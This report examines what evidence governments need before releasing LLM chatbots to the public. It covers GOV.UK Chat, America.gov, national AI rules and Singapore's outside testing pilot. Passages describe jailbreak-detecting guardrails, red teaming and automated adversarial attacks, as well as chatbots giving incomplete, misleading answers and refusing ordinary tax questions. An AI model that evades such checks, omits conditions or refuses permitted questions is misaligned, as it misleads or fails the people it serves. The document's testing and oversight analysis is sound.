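# What evidence justifies deploying a government chatbot to the whole public

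## What a government chatbot does and what a release decision must settle

A government chatbot uses a large language model to answer questions from the public on behalf of a government body. People might ask who has to file a tax return, how to renew a passport, or what help a new parent can get with childcare. Britain opened one to all users of its government app in spring 2026. The United States followed in September with America.gov, which draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). Singapore was testing its own by August, as reported in CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

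An agency whose chatbot gives sensible replies to most of what staff type into it must decide whether to release it to the whole public. Releasing it too early exposes people to wrong answers about their money or their legal status. Holding it back also has drawbacks. British government helplines take more than 100,000 calls a day, and people who don't want to wait can already put the same questions to a commercial chatbot.

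"Everyone" can also mean different things. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, switched on its chatbot in the GOV.UK app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May, according to its *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Users needed a smartphone, the app and a login, and had to opt in. The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. Robles's *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (2026) reports that America.gov opened as a public website on 29 September 2026, the same day the president signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with it.

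### One question, step by step

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. It builds its answer piece by piece from patterns in the training text, and its prose is just as fluent when those patterns lead to a wrong answer. A statement that the model presents as fact but that no source supports is called a hallucination. Agencies have a second problem because the training text stops at some date, while benefit rates change every year.

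The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant official pages and then has the model write an answer from them. Groundedness is the degree to which an answer contains only information from those pages. GOV.UK Chat can serve as the example because GDS has published a good deal about how this RAG system of its own works.

In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that explains tax to people who can't afford an adviser, describes a test it ran in May 2026. In one question, someone with a pension of £33,000 asks whether they must give back their "heating payment". This is officially called the Winter Fuel Payment, and a charge takes it back from people whose total taxable income is over £35,000.

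The Government Digital Service (GDS) prepares the chatbot's source material before anyone asks a question. GOV.UK holds more than 700,000 pages. GDS filters out documents that are likely to contain personal data or are poorly suited to a chatbot, which left about 100,000 pages in October 2025, according to its official record of the test version, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025). Software splits the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

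At this stage, a page may already be out of date or missing. It may be out of date because the chatbot searches an old copy or because the department never revised the original. To avoid old copies, GDS engineers in 2024 chose a feed that passes on changes almost instantly over a data store that could be days behind, as *Pilot Technical Architecture* (2024) explains. The feed can't correct a page that the department hasn't updated. A page may also be missing from the material the chatbot searches. ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* points out to accountants that the chatbot answers tax questions from the public guidance of HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, and not from HMRC's manuals.

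A simple pattern search first rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. It counts sixteen digits in a row as a card number, so it would presumably also reject a harmless sixteen-digit reference. The question then goes through a guardrail, a filter that checks a question before the model answers it or an answer before the user sees it. This guardrail is a separate call to an LLM, which returns "pass" or "fail" based on whether the user is attempting a jailbreak, a trick to get an answer that the chatbot's rules forbid.

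The model also chooses from a fixed set of response types, depending on whether the user has sent a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK content can answer, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The heating question should get through this step, but some others don't. A reporter for Which?, the British consumer organisation, asked how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and got "I cannot give advice" or "I can't answer that". A third attempt produced a notice that the response had failed the content guidelines, and a reworded question failed too. GDS built the chatbot not to give advice, so it may be working as designed, but the user still doesn't get an explanation of the rules, which might have helped.

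The system then retrieves chunks that are close in meaning to the question, so "heating payment" can lead to a page about the Winter Fuel Payment. A further ranking step favours document types that are more current and relevant, but GDS concedes that "some edge cases remain". One might involve Britain's separate Cold Weather Payment, which has different conditions. If the search ranked that page first, the model would write a clear and faithful summary of the wrong scheme.

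The model then writes an answer using the question and the chunks, each with a description of its page and the headings above it. It is instructed to use only this material and to cite it. If GOV.UK covers only part of the question, the chatbot should give a partial answer and point to the nearest guidance. GDS also tells the model to ignore its training data, but a prompt cannot enforce this, so the model could still invent facts.

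Most of the faults that outside testers have described, though, are answers that leave out a condition. LITRG's pensioner got the reply "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is true if the pension is the person's only income, but not if they also receive enough rent or interest. Further down, the answer suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right guidance, but LITRG worries about readers who stop at the first line. Similarly, when Which? asked about tax on rent, the chatbot explained the £1,000 tax-free allowance correctly but didn't mention that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses. Each sentence in such an answer matches an official page, so the answer can score well on groundedness and still mislead the person who asked. GDS therefore grades completeness separately.

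LITRG also found a plain error. When asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the chatbot said it would not. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so tax may well be due. LITRG saw only the answer, so it could not tell whether the search missed the right page or the model left out the rule, but GDS can find out from its logs.

An output guardrail checks each draft answer before the user sees it. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes this as another LLM call, which compares the draft with a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any that it breaks. The published examples include personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. GDS keeps the full list private, and its public descriptions mention no rule that checks a tax threshold against the source page. GDS added the guardrail after red teaming (deliberate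 attempts by testers to make the system misbehave) exposed problems that the team didn't think better instructions could fix. *Output guardrails* (2024), the design note from that time, says a filter that blocked too much would restrict the service, while one that let some inappropriate messages through was "acceptable in a closed pilot". The team would have to make that judgement again for a release to the whole public.

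The chatbot gives the user an answer, links to the pages behind it and a reminder to check them. The entry on human review in the official record describes the user, who can follow the links, but no official who looks at answers before they go out.

### Why the official source raises the stakes

Commercial chatbots make all of these mistakes too, but one difference is that a government chatbot speaks with official authority. On the day America.gov opened, its chatbot answered a question about the 2020 presidential election by citing federal assessments that had found no fraud on a scale that changed the outcome. Senator Adam Schiff shared its statement that Joe Biden had won as "a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Schiff was mocking the president, but the joke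 works only because people read the chatbot's output as the government's own words. A day later the chatbot declined to answer the same question, and nobody outside the government could say whether officials had changed its settings. Whatever testing was done before launch, the public no longer got the original answer.

The government promises that America.gov answers only from official government sources, so its health answers can be no better than what the health agencies publish. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder (2026) asked it 37 questions on topics including autism and vaccines, and found that it got some right and some wrong.

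People also can't switch to another provider of government services. They may ask a commercial chatbot about tax, but there is only one tax authority, and it will apply its own rules whatever the chatbot told them. The British government has promised to keep helplines open, and Singapore's agencies say their chatbot doesn't replace helplines or officers. Helplines matter for the release decision because a wrong answer does less harm when the person can easily ring someone and check.

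The rules also depend on personal circumstances that the chatbot can't see. According to its privacy notice, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), GOV.UK Chat has no access to what a person has told other government services, so it works from what the user types. People who don't know that their total income counts will not think to mention their savings.

Which? explains that someone who acts on a wrong tax answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax and may also face a penalty. HMRC may have to stand by its own wrong advice, but only if it was reasonable to rely on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power. Which? thinks that argument is unlikely to succeed because the app repeatedly tells people to double-check. The terms of use, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), make users responsible for checking the accuracy of answers, and the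 *GOV.UK app terms and conditions* do not guarantee that information is accurate, current or complete.

There is a case for making users bear the loss from a government chatbot's errors. Taxpayers who misread a GOV.UK page already bear theirs, and a state that had to honour every wrong answer might never release a chatbot. But a GOV.UK page shows readers the conditions that apply. If a chatbot's summary omits one, users have to suspect that something is missing, and those who most need a plain-English answer are often the least able to do that.

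### Informing, acting and deciding

So far these chatbots only provide information. According to its official record, GOV.UK Chat "does not make decisions or take actions on behalf of users", so the record lists no route of appeal. At launch, America.gov could explain what an application required but could not submit one. A chatbot that acts would file the form or change the address, while one that decides would grant or refuse the benefit. GDS says it will experiment with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks, to support more complex queries.

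Informing, acting and deciding differ in when someone can catch an error. If a chatbot gives wrong information, the user may follow the link and notice the mistake before relying on it. A wrong action changes a record before anyone has checked it, and a wrong decision takes away money or status, so people need a way to contest it. Evidence that a chatbot informs well is therefore weak evidence that it would act well.

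The distinction between giving information and making decisions is less clear for the user. Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for a benefit, and they don't apply. There is no official decision to appeal, but the person goes without the money just as if the agency had refused their claim. An agency therefore can't settle the question of harm just by classifying its chatbot as an information tool.

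### What the evidence has to answer

GDS put the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat at 90% across all topics, by its own grading standard. Based on a much smaller set of questions, LITRG suspected that accuracy was lower for tax. Both could be right, since accuracy on one topic can be lower than the average across all of them.

Chatbot errors vary in severity, so a count that treats them all equally would miss most of what matters. A needless refusal may waste five minutes of someone's time, while a false assurance about tax on the gift of a house could leave them with a penalty and a tax bill they never planned for.

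A release decision must settle which users the chatbot serves well enough. People with a single pension and people with four sources of income may get answers of very different quality from the same system. Quality may also vary by language. The British government launched GOV.UK Chat without translation because it could not yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate.

A release decision must compare the chatbot with what people would otherwise use. A chatbot with known faults may still be better than a long wait on the phone or an hour of searching. It may or may not be better than commercial assistants, which, as Governing notes, are becoming people's first point of contact with public services, whether or not governments planned for it.

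GDS may not notice a wrong answer, even though it stores questions and answers for 12 months. *Support GOV.UK Chat* describes an administrative tool that the GDS team has for observing how people use the chatbot, and the 2024 plans for the pilot gave "any liability issues" as one reason to keep a log. But a user wrongly told that no tax is due has no reason to complain, and may learn of the mistake only when HMRC writes to them.

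## What national rules require an agency to show before release

An agency may never hear about its chatbot's worst mistakes after launch, so the evidence it must show before release matters a great deal. The United States requires a detailed list of evidence for AI that shapes decisions, but this may not cover a chatbot that only gives information. Britain requires central departments to publish a description of any such chatbot, but addresses testing only in guidance. Canada's strictest duties concern official decisions, Australia's centre on an impact assessment, and the European Union requires a notice telling users that they are talking to a machine. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy rate for a chatbot's answers.

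### The American list of evidence

The main rules for US federal agencies are in a memo known as M-25-21, whose full title is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It was issued on 3 April 2025 by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management. Much of the memo urges agencies to adopt AI faster. Its main safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, which means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil rights, health and safety, or access to critical government services.

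For high-impact AI, an agency must:

1. test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes, and plan how to reduce the risks;
2. complete a written impact assessment before deployment;
3. monitor the system afterwards for faults and harmful effects, with periodic human review where feasible;
4. train the staff who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits harm;
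6. offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. let users and the public give feedback, and take account of it.

At release, most of the evidence comes from the testing and the impact assessment. The other practices mainly concern how the agency runs the system.

Under the memo, an agency that buys its model from a company and can't inspect the code or training data may test the system by asking it questions and looking at the answers. The memo doesn't specify how many questions the agency must ask or which topics they must cover, and it sets no minimum score for release.

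In the impact assessment, the agency must state what the AI is for and what benefit it expects, using metrics or qualitative analysis, and compare that benefit with its existing processes. For a benefits chatbot, the comparison would be with the phone line or the search page. The agency must also describe the quality of its data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and when it will reassess the system, and it must consider the effects of not using the AI.

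An independent reviewer, who works for the same agency but took no part in developing the system, then reads the assessment. Any comments go into the file and to the official who signs to accept the risk. The memo gives the reviewer no veto, so the official can sign even if the review is highly critical.

This arrangement has some merit, because a tax official is better placed than most outside auditors to spot a wrong answer about tax, and the signature identifies who made the decision. But the reviewer may report to the same managers who want the launch, and the memo does not require the agency to publish the review.

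If an agency hasn't put the seven practices in place for a high-impact use, it must stop using the AI. It must also have a plan to suspend a system that is "not performing at an appropriate level", but the agency decides what level is appropriate. In practice, an agency can break the rules much more easily by skipping a test than by doing badly on one. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so someone misled by a chatbot presumably couldn't rely on the memo in court.

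An agency can proceed without all seven practices in two ways. One is a pilot, a release limited in users, time or scope. The agency's chief AI officer must certify the pilot, people should be able to opt in and out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices "where practicable". The memo sets no maximum number of users or months, but a release to the whole public could hardly count as limited in scale. An agency can therefore use the exemption to gather evidence but not to skip the practices at full launch.

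The chief AI officer can also waive individual practices after finding in writing that following them would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer can't delegate this power, and must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it.

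### Whether the memo covers a chatbot that only informs

A person may never apply for a benefit because a chatbot wrongly ruled it out. Whether a federal agency had to follow the seven practices for that chatbot depends on the meaning of "principal basis".

On a narrow reading, it did not, because the agency made no decision about this person. The memo presumes AI to be high-impact when it serves as "a principal basis for an agency decision or action" for certain listed purposes. One of them is the ability to apply for critical federal services and benefits, which seems to cover a chatbot that explains how to apply. But if the chatbot only explains a form, there may be no agency decision or action, and the presumption would not apply.

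The memo can also be read more broadly, because its definition of high-impact AI refers to "decisions or actions" without specifying whose. The person in the example decided not to apply because of what the chatbot told them, and that decision significantly affected their access to a government service. The memo tells agencies to base their final determination on the definition, and it describes the list as not exhaustive. Its discussion of risk also includes AI that "merely informs" a decision, although that passage explains how harm can arise and doesn't settle which systems the seven practices cover.

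The wider reading fits the purpose of the safeguards better, but an agency that wants to release a chatbot quickly has an incentive to choose the narrow one. Agencies have read the phrase narrowly elsewhere. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets policy on federal staffing, told agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and the logic provides the justification for the decision.

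Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that an AI recommendation about a candidate will still strongly influence who gets the job. Under M-25-21, an AI use can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

OPM's reasoning wouldn't help an agency with a public chatbot, because officials don't review each answer. The agency would instead have to argue that it isn't making a decision. Oddly, the seven practices could then apply to a tool that advises a benefits officer, who may catch its mistakes, but not to one that gives the same advice directly to a claimant.

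The narrow reading would be harder to defend if a chatbot also screened people for eligibility or controlled who could submit an application, because it would then come much closer to an agency action. The same would be true if it translated for a claimant in an exchange that directly informs an agency's decision, since the memo lists that kind of translation separately. America.gov, which only explained applications at launch, is near the boundary.

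If a chatbot isn't high-impact, OMB memo M-25-21 would not require the agency to test it before launch or to have anyone review the results. The agency still has to include the chatbot in its annual inventory of AI uses, subject to a few exceptions, and comply with privacy law. The memo also refers agencies to OMB's separate standards for the information they give the public.

### How agencies met the April 2026 deadline

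Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the seven practices for each high-impact use or stop that use. Most of what is known about the results concerns tools other than public chatbots, but it shows how agencies interpret the rules when labeling a tool high-impact would create work for them.

The 2025 inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 12% were high-impact, and that agencies had determined another 110 were not, even though they fell into a category presumed to be high-impact. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the data, found that many agencies justified these determinations by saying that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. She called the definition "extremely narrow".

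After the deadline, FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed the independent review was unfinished. Several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update.

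Other agencies removed the high-impact label from some of their systems. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for an AI records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two of Microsoft's Copilot products at one of its laboratories. These changes may have been correct, since a general office assistant isn't obviously used to make decisions about people, and the Office of Personnel Management's chief information officer has complained that agencies were "overly cautious" about hiring tools. But removing the label also removes the duty to comply, so an agency facing a deadline isn't neutral when it decides whether the label applies.

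The Department of Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department's border agency downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased its earlier answers about risk management. The department's immigration enforcement agency moved a licence plate tool back to pilot status, which is exempt, although the department had said the tool became operational in September 2025. However, the department gave one airport screening tool a stricter label than before.

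The Department of Health and Human Services runs many services that affect people's lives, yet it classed only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, compared with 59% of uses at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* Differences in the two departments' work could explain some of the gap, but it is hard to know how much because the explanations for individual uses can be as short as two sentences.

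In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, a watchdog within the agency, disputed the agency's view that a fraud-detection pilot was not high-impact. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers held to this view even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The agency agreed to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. Its inventory had not listed the pilot, so a member of the public could not have questioned the classification.

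Even a complete inventory entry would reveal little about a chatbot's quality. OMB requires agencies to answer multiple-choice questions on whether they have tested a deployed high-impact system, assessed its impact and had it reviewed. The form has no field for the test results. An agency whose chatbot got 60% of its test questions right could give the same answer about testing as one whose chatbot got 99%.

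An unofficial tally, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, found that agencies reported completed pre-deployment testing for 45 of their 445 high-impact uses and an established appeal process for 16. About seven in ten entries left these questions blank, but OMB requires answers only for fully deployed uses, and many of the 445 were still in development or on trial. Agencies also fill in the forms themselves and differ in how much detail they give, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* points out, so the tally is weaker evidence of what agencies did than of what they disclosed.

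Agencies hardly used waivers. FedScoop's April reporting found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool that the department had already classed as not high-impact. Agencies may have found it easier to class a system as not high-impact, which removes all seven practices, than to use a waiver, which removes only the practices it names and needs recertifying each year.

### What a second American memo adds for language models

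A later memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), does cover chatbots that only provide information. Vought signed it in December 2025. It applies to any LLM an agency buys, for any use, except in national security systems. It implements an executive order that requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

When an agency invites bids for an LLM, it must ask the vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, resources that help users, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. The summary document often includes known risks and scores on standard tests, but the memo doesn't specify required tests or minimum scores.

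The memo mentions public-facing models only in a footnote, which allows agencies to decide that such models need more documentation. The memo's examples of what they might request include steps the vendor took to keep outputs factual and grounded, bias test results, scores in several languages, and features that make the model cite its sources. Any of these would be useful to an agency planning a chatbot, but the agency does not have to request any of them.

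Vendor documents can't replace a test of the finished service. A model may score well on general factual questions and still leave out a condition when it summarises a particular agency's page, as happened with the heating payment. The vendor may never have seen that page or the search software that found it.

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), Merve Hickok, whose organisation campaigns for stricter rules on government AI, objects that vendors evaluate their own products and that the memo does not require independent evaluation. She also points out that agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and that user complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. The memo does require agencies to set up their own reporting process, but only for agency users.

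Agencies should write the contract so that they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Ending the contract would penalize the vendor, but not an agency that released a poor chatbot. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### Britain's duty to publish

In Britain, the rule that most clearly covers a government chatbot is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect the public. The standard covers GOV.UK Chat because it interacts directly with the public, whether or not it influences decisions.

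The record for GOV.UK Chat describes the design in enough detail for an outsider to know where to start criticising it. However, the record dates from October 2025 and describes a test version, and GDS switched the chatbot on in the app five months later. The standard requires departments to describe a tool, but it doesn't require the tool to perform well or anyone to approve the description before launch. Departments must follow it as a matter of government policy, not under an act of Parliament.

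The government's 2025 AI Playbook deals with quality more directly. When a chatbot answers too quickly for a person to review each reply, it advises teams to test the product fully before deployment and to keep checking it once it is live. This advice is sensible for GOV.UK Chat, but it is not binding, and the Playbook doesn't define full testing precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether a team has done it.

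The cross-government AI Testing Framework, which a community of government testers released in beta in June 2025, gives more detail. It provides a shared baseline that departments can adapt, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's post *How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (CDDO, 2025). The framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, lists more than twenty qualities to consider, from fairness to speed. Under the framework, testers of generative AI should concentrate on factual accuracy, appropriate and harmless output, and unpredictable behaviour.

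The framework's most useful instruction may be that teams should write down their performance targets during planning. A team that does this can't decide later that a disappointing result was good enough. But the team also chooses the target. One of the framework's examples is a model that reaches 92% accuracy against a target of 90%, but this only illustrates how to record a result. No British rule specified a target for GDS to meet with GOV.UK Chat.

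A governance board then decides from the evidence whether to go ahead. External assessors take part "where applicable". The framework suggests that systems that could endanger lives or determine someone's legal position may need an outside audit before deployment, while lower-risk tools can have lighter checks. A department that regards its chatbot as an information service could reasonably put it in the lower-risk group.

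The framework describes itself as "not a checklist or a rigid standard". This flexibility is reasonable, since a typo corrector and a diagnostic tool can do very different amounts of harm and should not have to meet the same accuracy figure. But departments can adapt the framework as they like, so it is hard to say what would count as failing it.

Data protection law, equality law and the accessibility regulations for public bodies apply to a chatbot as they do to other public services, and the framework doesn't replace them. For accessibility, it refers to a published technical standard, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (version 2.2, level AA). A British team therefore has a firmer external test for whether a blind person can operate its chatbot than for whether the answers are correct.

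### Canada, Australia and the European Union

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments when they use a system to make an administrative decision about someone, or an assessment that supports one. The department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four impact levels, and publish the result before the system goes into production. It must also test for bias and other unintended outcomes. For systems at the second level or above, the directive requires a peer review by experts, who can come from universities or other governments. This is a stronger check than the American review, whose reviewer works for the agency.

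A chatbot that only explains the rules makes no administrative decision, so it will usually fall outside the directive. Canada's non-binding guide to generative AI does cover it. The guide treats a public chatbot as a riskier use than drafting or brainstorming, and advises institutions to tell people they are dealing with an AI tool. As in the United States, the rules with the most demanding evidence requirements apply to decisions.

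Australia tested a draft impact assessment before making one compulsory. Staff from 21 agencies volunteered to use it between September and November 2024, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. The officer in charge first described the proposed use's purpose, expected benefits and main risks. If every risk was low, an executive could approve the use at that point. If any risk was medium or high, the officer had to complete eight more sections, including a legal review.

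Nearly two-thirds of survey respondents said the draft helped them find risks their existing processes would have missed. But most participants tried it on simple, low-risk uses and stopped after the first stage, and only a handful assessed systems already in use. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how well the assessment would work for a public chatbot about to go live.

The draft had a weakness that would matter for a public chatbot. It told officers to rate each risk after accounting for planned safeguards. A team that trusted its output guardrail could therefore rate the risk of wrong answers as low and never reach the detailed questions about whether the guardrail worked. The Digital Transformation Agency recommended that the next version have officers rate risks before accounting for safeguards. In the survey of participants, 43% of responses also mentioned the risk ratings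 in general as challenging.

At the time of the pilot, Australia had no mandatory rules for individual uses of AI. An updated policy that took effect in December 2025 requires an impact assessment for uses that meet certain criteria. One criterion is that the public deals directly with the AI without human review, which is true of most government chatbots.

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these instruments that is a general law with fines. Anyone who provides an AI system that interacts directly with people must make sure those people know it is AI, unless that is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers an agency that puts its own chatbot into service. A line of text at the top of the chat would normally be enough, and the duty doesn't depend on the quality of the answers.

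The Act's heavier duties apply to a list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, document it, allow for human oversight and declare its accuracy. For most uses on the list, the provider checks its own compliance. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a percentage.

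A chatbot that explains the general conditions for a benefit probably isn't evaluating anyone's eligibility. If it collects a claimant's income and savings and then tells them whether they qualify, the case for calling it high-risk is much stronger. The high-risk duties were also originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for the listed uses until December 2027 at the latest. Under either timetable, a chatbot that only gives general information has to meet only the disclosure duty.

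### The rules side by side

No rule in the table requires an agency to hire an outside firm to test its finished chatbot, though Singapore's AI Verify Foundation has arranged such tests for some applications.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the agency must produce | Who checks | Required accuracy | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, M-25-21 | AI that is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects; often read to exclude chatbots that only inform | Pre-deployment tests, an impact assessment and arrangements for monitoring, oversight and appeals | A reviewer in the same agency; an official signs to accept the risk | None; the agency judges what is appropriate | The agency must stop using the AI, unless a pilot exemption or waiver applies |
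| US, M-26-04 | Purchase of an LLM | Four kinds of vendor information; more for public-facing models if the agency wishes | The agency, using the vendor's documents | None | The agency can end the contract if the vendor refuses to correct violations |
| UK, Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Direct interaction with the public, or significant influence on decisions | A published description of the tool | No approval needed before launch | None | No automatic bar on release |
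| UK, AI Playbook and AI Testing Framework | Government use of AI; both are guidance | Tests in proportion to the risk, against the team's own targets | A governance board; outside assessors where applicable | None; the team sets its own | The board can refuse release |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | A published impact assessment and tests for bias | Peer reviewers from the second level upwards | None | The department may not put the system into production without the assessment |
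| Australia, impact assessment | Uses that meet set criteria, including direct public use without human review | A risk assessment, with more detail if a risk is medium or high | Agency officials and, for riskier uses in the draft version, lawyers | None | In the draft version, a medium or high risk led to a fuller assessment |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | AI that interacts directly with people | A notice that the user is dealing with AI | National authorities | None | Fines are possible, but each country decides whether to fine its public bodies |
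| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses, such as evaluating eligibility for benefits | Risk management, documentation, human oversight and declared accuracy | Usually the provider itself, with national authorities supervising | An "appropriate" level, with no figure | Authorities can order corrections or withdrawal |

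## Singapore's tests of finished applications by outside firms

In March and April 2025, specialist firms tested 17 AI applications that other organisations were running or preparing to release, including an airport's public chatbot and a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports. A non-profit owned by a Singapore government agency arranged the tests, and everyone took part voluntarily. The published reports explain in detail how to test a finished chatbot but contain almost no scores. Singapore's own agencies work under separate rules, which the government has only partly published.

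### What AI Verify checks

AI Verify is a voluntary scheme for checking AI systems against 11 widely recognised principles, such as fairness, transparency and accountability. It comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's digital industries. In 2023 IMDA set up the non-profit AI Verify Foundation to develop testing tools with outside contributors. The Foundation has more than 200 members, including Google, Microsoft and Resaro, a firm that sells AI tests.

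*AI testing and governance framework*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, says the scheme consists of a framework of criteria, software that runs the checks, and a report that the software generates. Some checks concern process, such as the framework's recommendation that organisations regularly test for safety and possible harms. Others are technical tests, which run the system and measure, for example, whether it makes more mistakes about women than about men.

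The original technical tests suit older kinds of AI, such as a model that scores loan applications, better than a chatbot that writes paragraphs about tax. In 2024 the Foundation released Project Moonshot, a free toolkit for testing language models and the applications built on them.

An AI Verify report doesn't certify that a system is safe. A company could truthfully report that it tests its chatbot regularly even if the chatbot does badly every time. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) defends the voluntary approach by saying that testing standards are still developing. In a 2026 parliamentary reply, MDDI described AI Verify as practical support. Making immature tests compulsory could lock in bad ones, but a voluntary scheme lets a company that expects a poor result skip testing.

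### Why the Foundation turned to whole applications

Much earlier testing of language models looked at the model alone, for example whether it would produce hateful or dangerous text. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) gives two reasons for testing the whole application instead.

The harm a hallucination can do depends on where the application is used. One from a hospital's system can do much more harm than one from a staff helpdesk, even if both use the same model. An application also connects the model to documents, search software and filters, and any of these can fail. A test of the model alone would miss a search that ranked the wrong page first.

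### The 2025 pilot

The Foundation launched its Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 with 17 deployers (organisations that run or supply an AI application) and 16 testing firms. Some deployers and testers paired up on their own, and the Foundation matched others. About half of the organisations were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other jurisdictions.

Each application had to be live or intended for release. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application. It had to test the application itself, not just the model or the deployer's procedures.

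Only five of the 17 applications served customers or citizens, and the other 12 served staff. Across all 17, 12 had a human in the loop who could catch a bad output. Sixteen were live, although seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. The pilot is therefore mostly evidence about testing staff tools after launch, and a chatbot that answers the whole public with nobody checking is a harder case.

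HealthHub AI, one of the closer matches, is a health assistant for the public from Synapxe, which runs technology for Singapore's public healthcare system. Synapxe's concerns included content that could harm someone's wellbeing, for instance on mental health or alcohol. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) describes how the testing firm AIDX tested the chatbot with its own platform, which generates adversarial test cases. One measure scored how well the chatbot blocked requests that its policy forbids. A high score would be reassuring about dangerous requests, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot answers ordinary health questions correctly.

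Two firms tested AskMax, Changi Airport's chatbot. PRISM Eval used automated attacks to look for harmful output in six categories, including hate and illegal activity. Guardrails AI simulated many realistic conversations. The tests also covered false refusals, which the airport measured as the share of refused requests that the chatbot should have been able to answer from its sources. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) lists platform upgrades during testing among the difficulties. A result from before an upgrade may not hold for the version passengers use now.

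Testers in the pilot rarely found a standard question set that fitted the application. Standard sets were useful for general risks such as toxic content, but testers couldn't use them to check whether a chatbot answered correctly from its owner's documents. Few deployers had enough past data to test with, so several testers used AI to generate realistic questions. The Foundation also advises testers to examine an application's intermediate steps, such as what the search retrieved, as well as the final answer.

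Most testers used LLM-as-judge, in which a language model grades another system's answers, and about as many used human reviewers. The Foundation concluded that human grading alone can't keep up with large tests, but that people must design the automated graders carefully and check them against human judgement. It also found human experts essential at every stage, from choosing the risks to interpreting the results. The Foundation's Shameek Kundu told The Straits Times that "the technology is not good enough for us to blindly trust."

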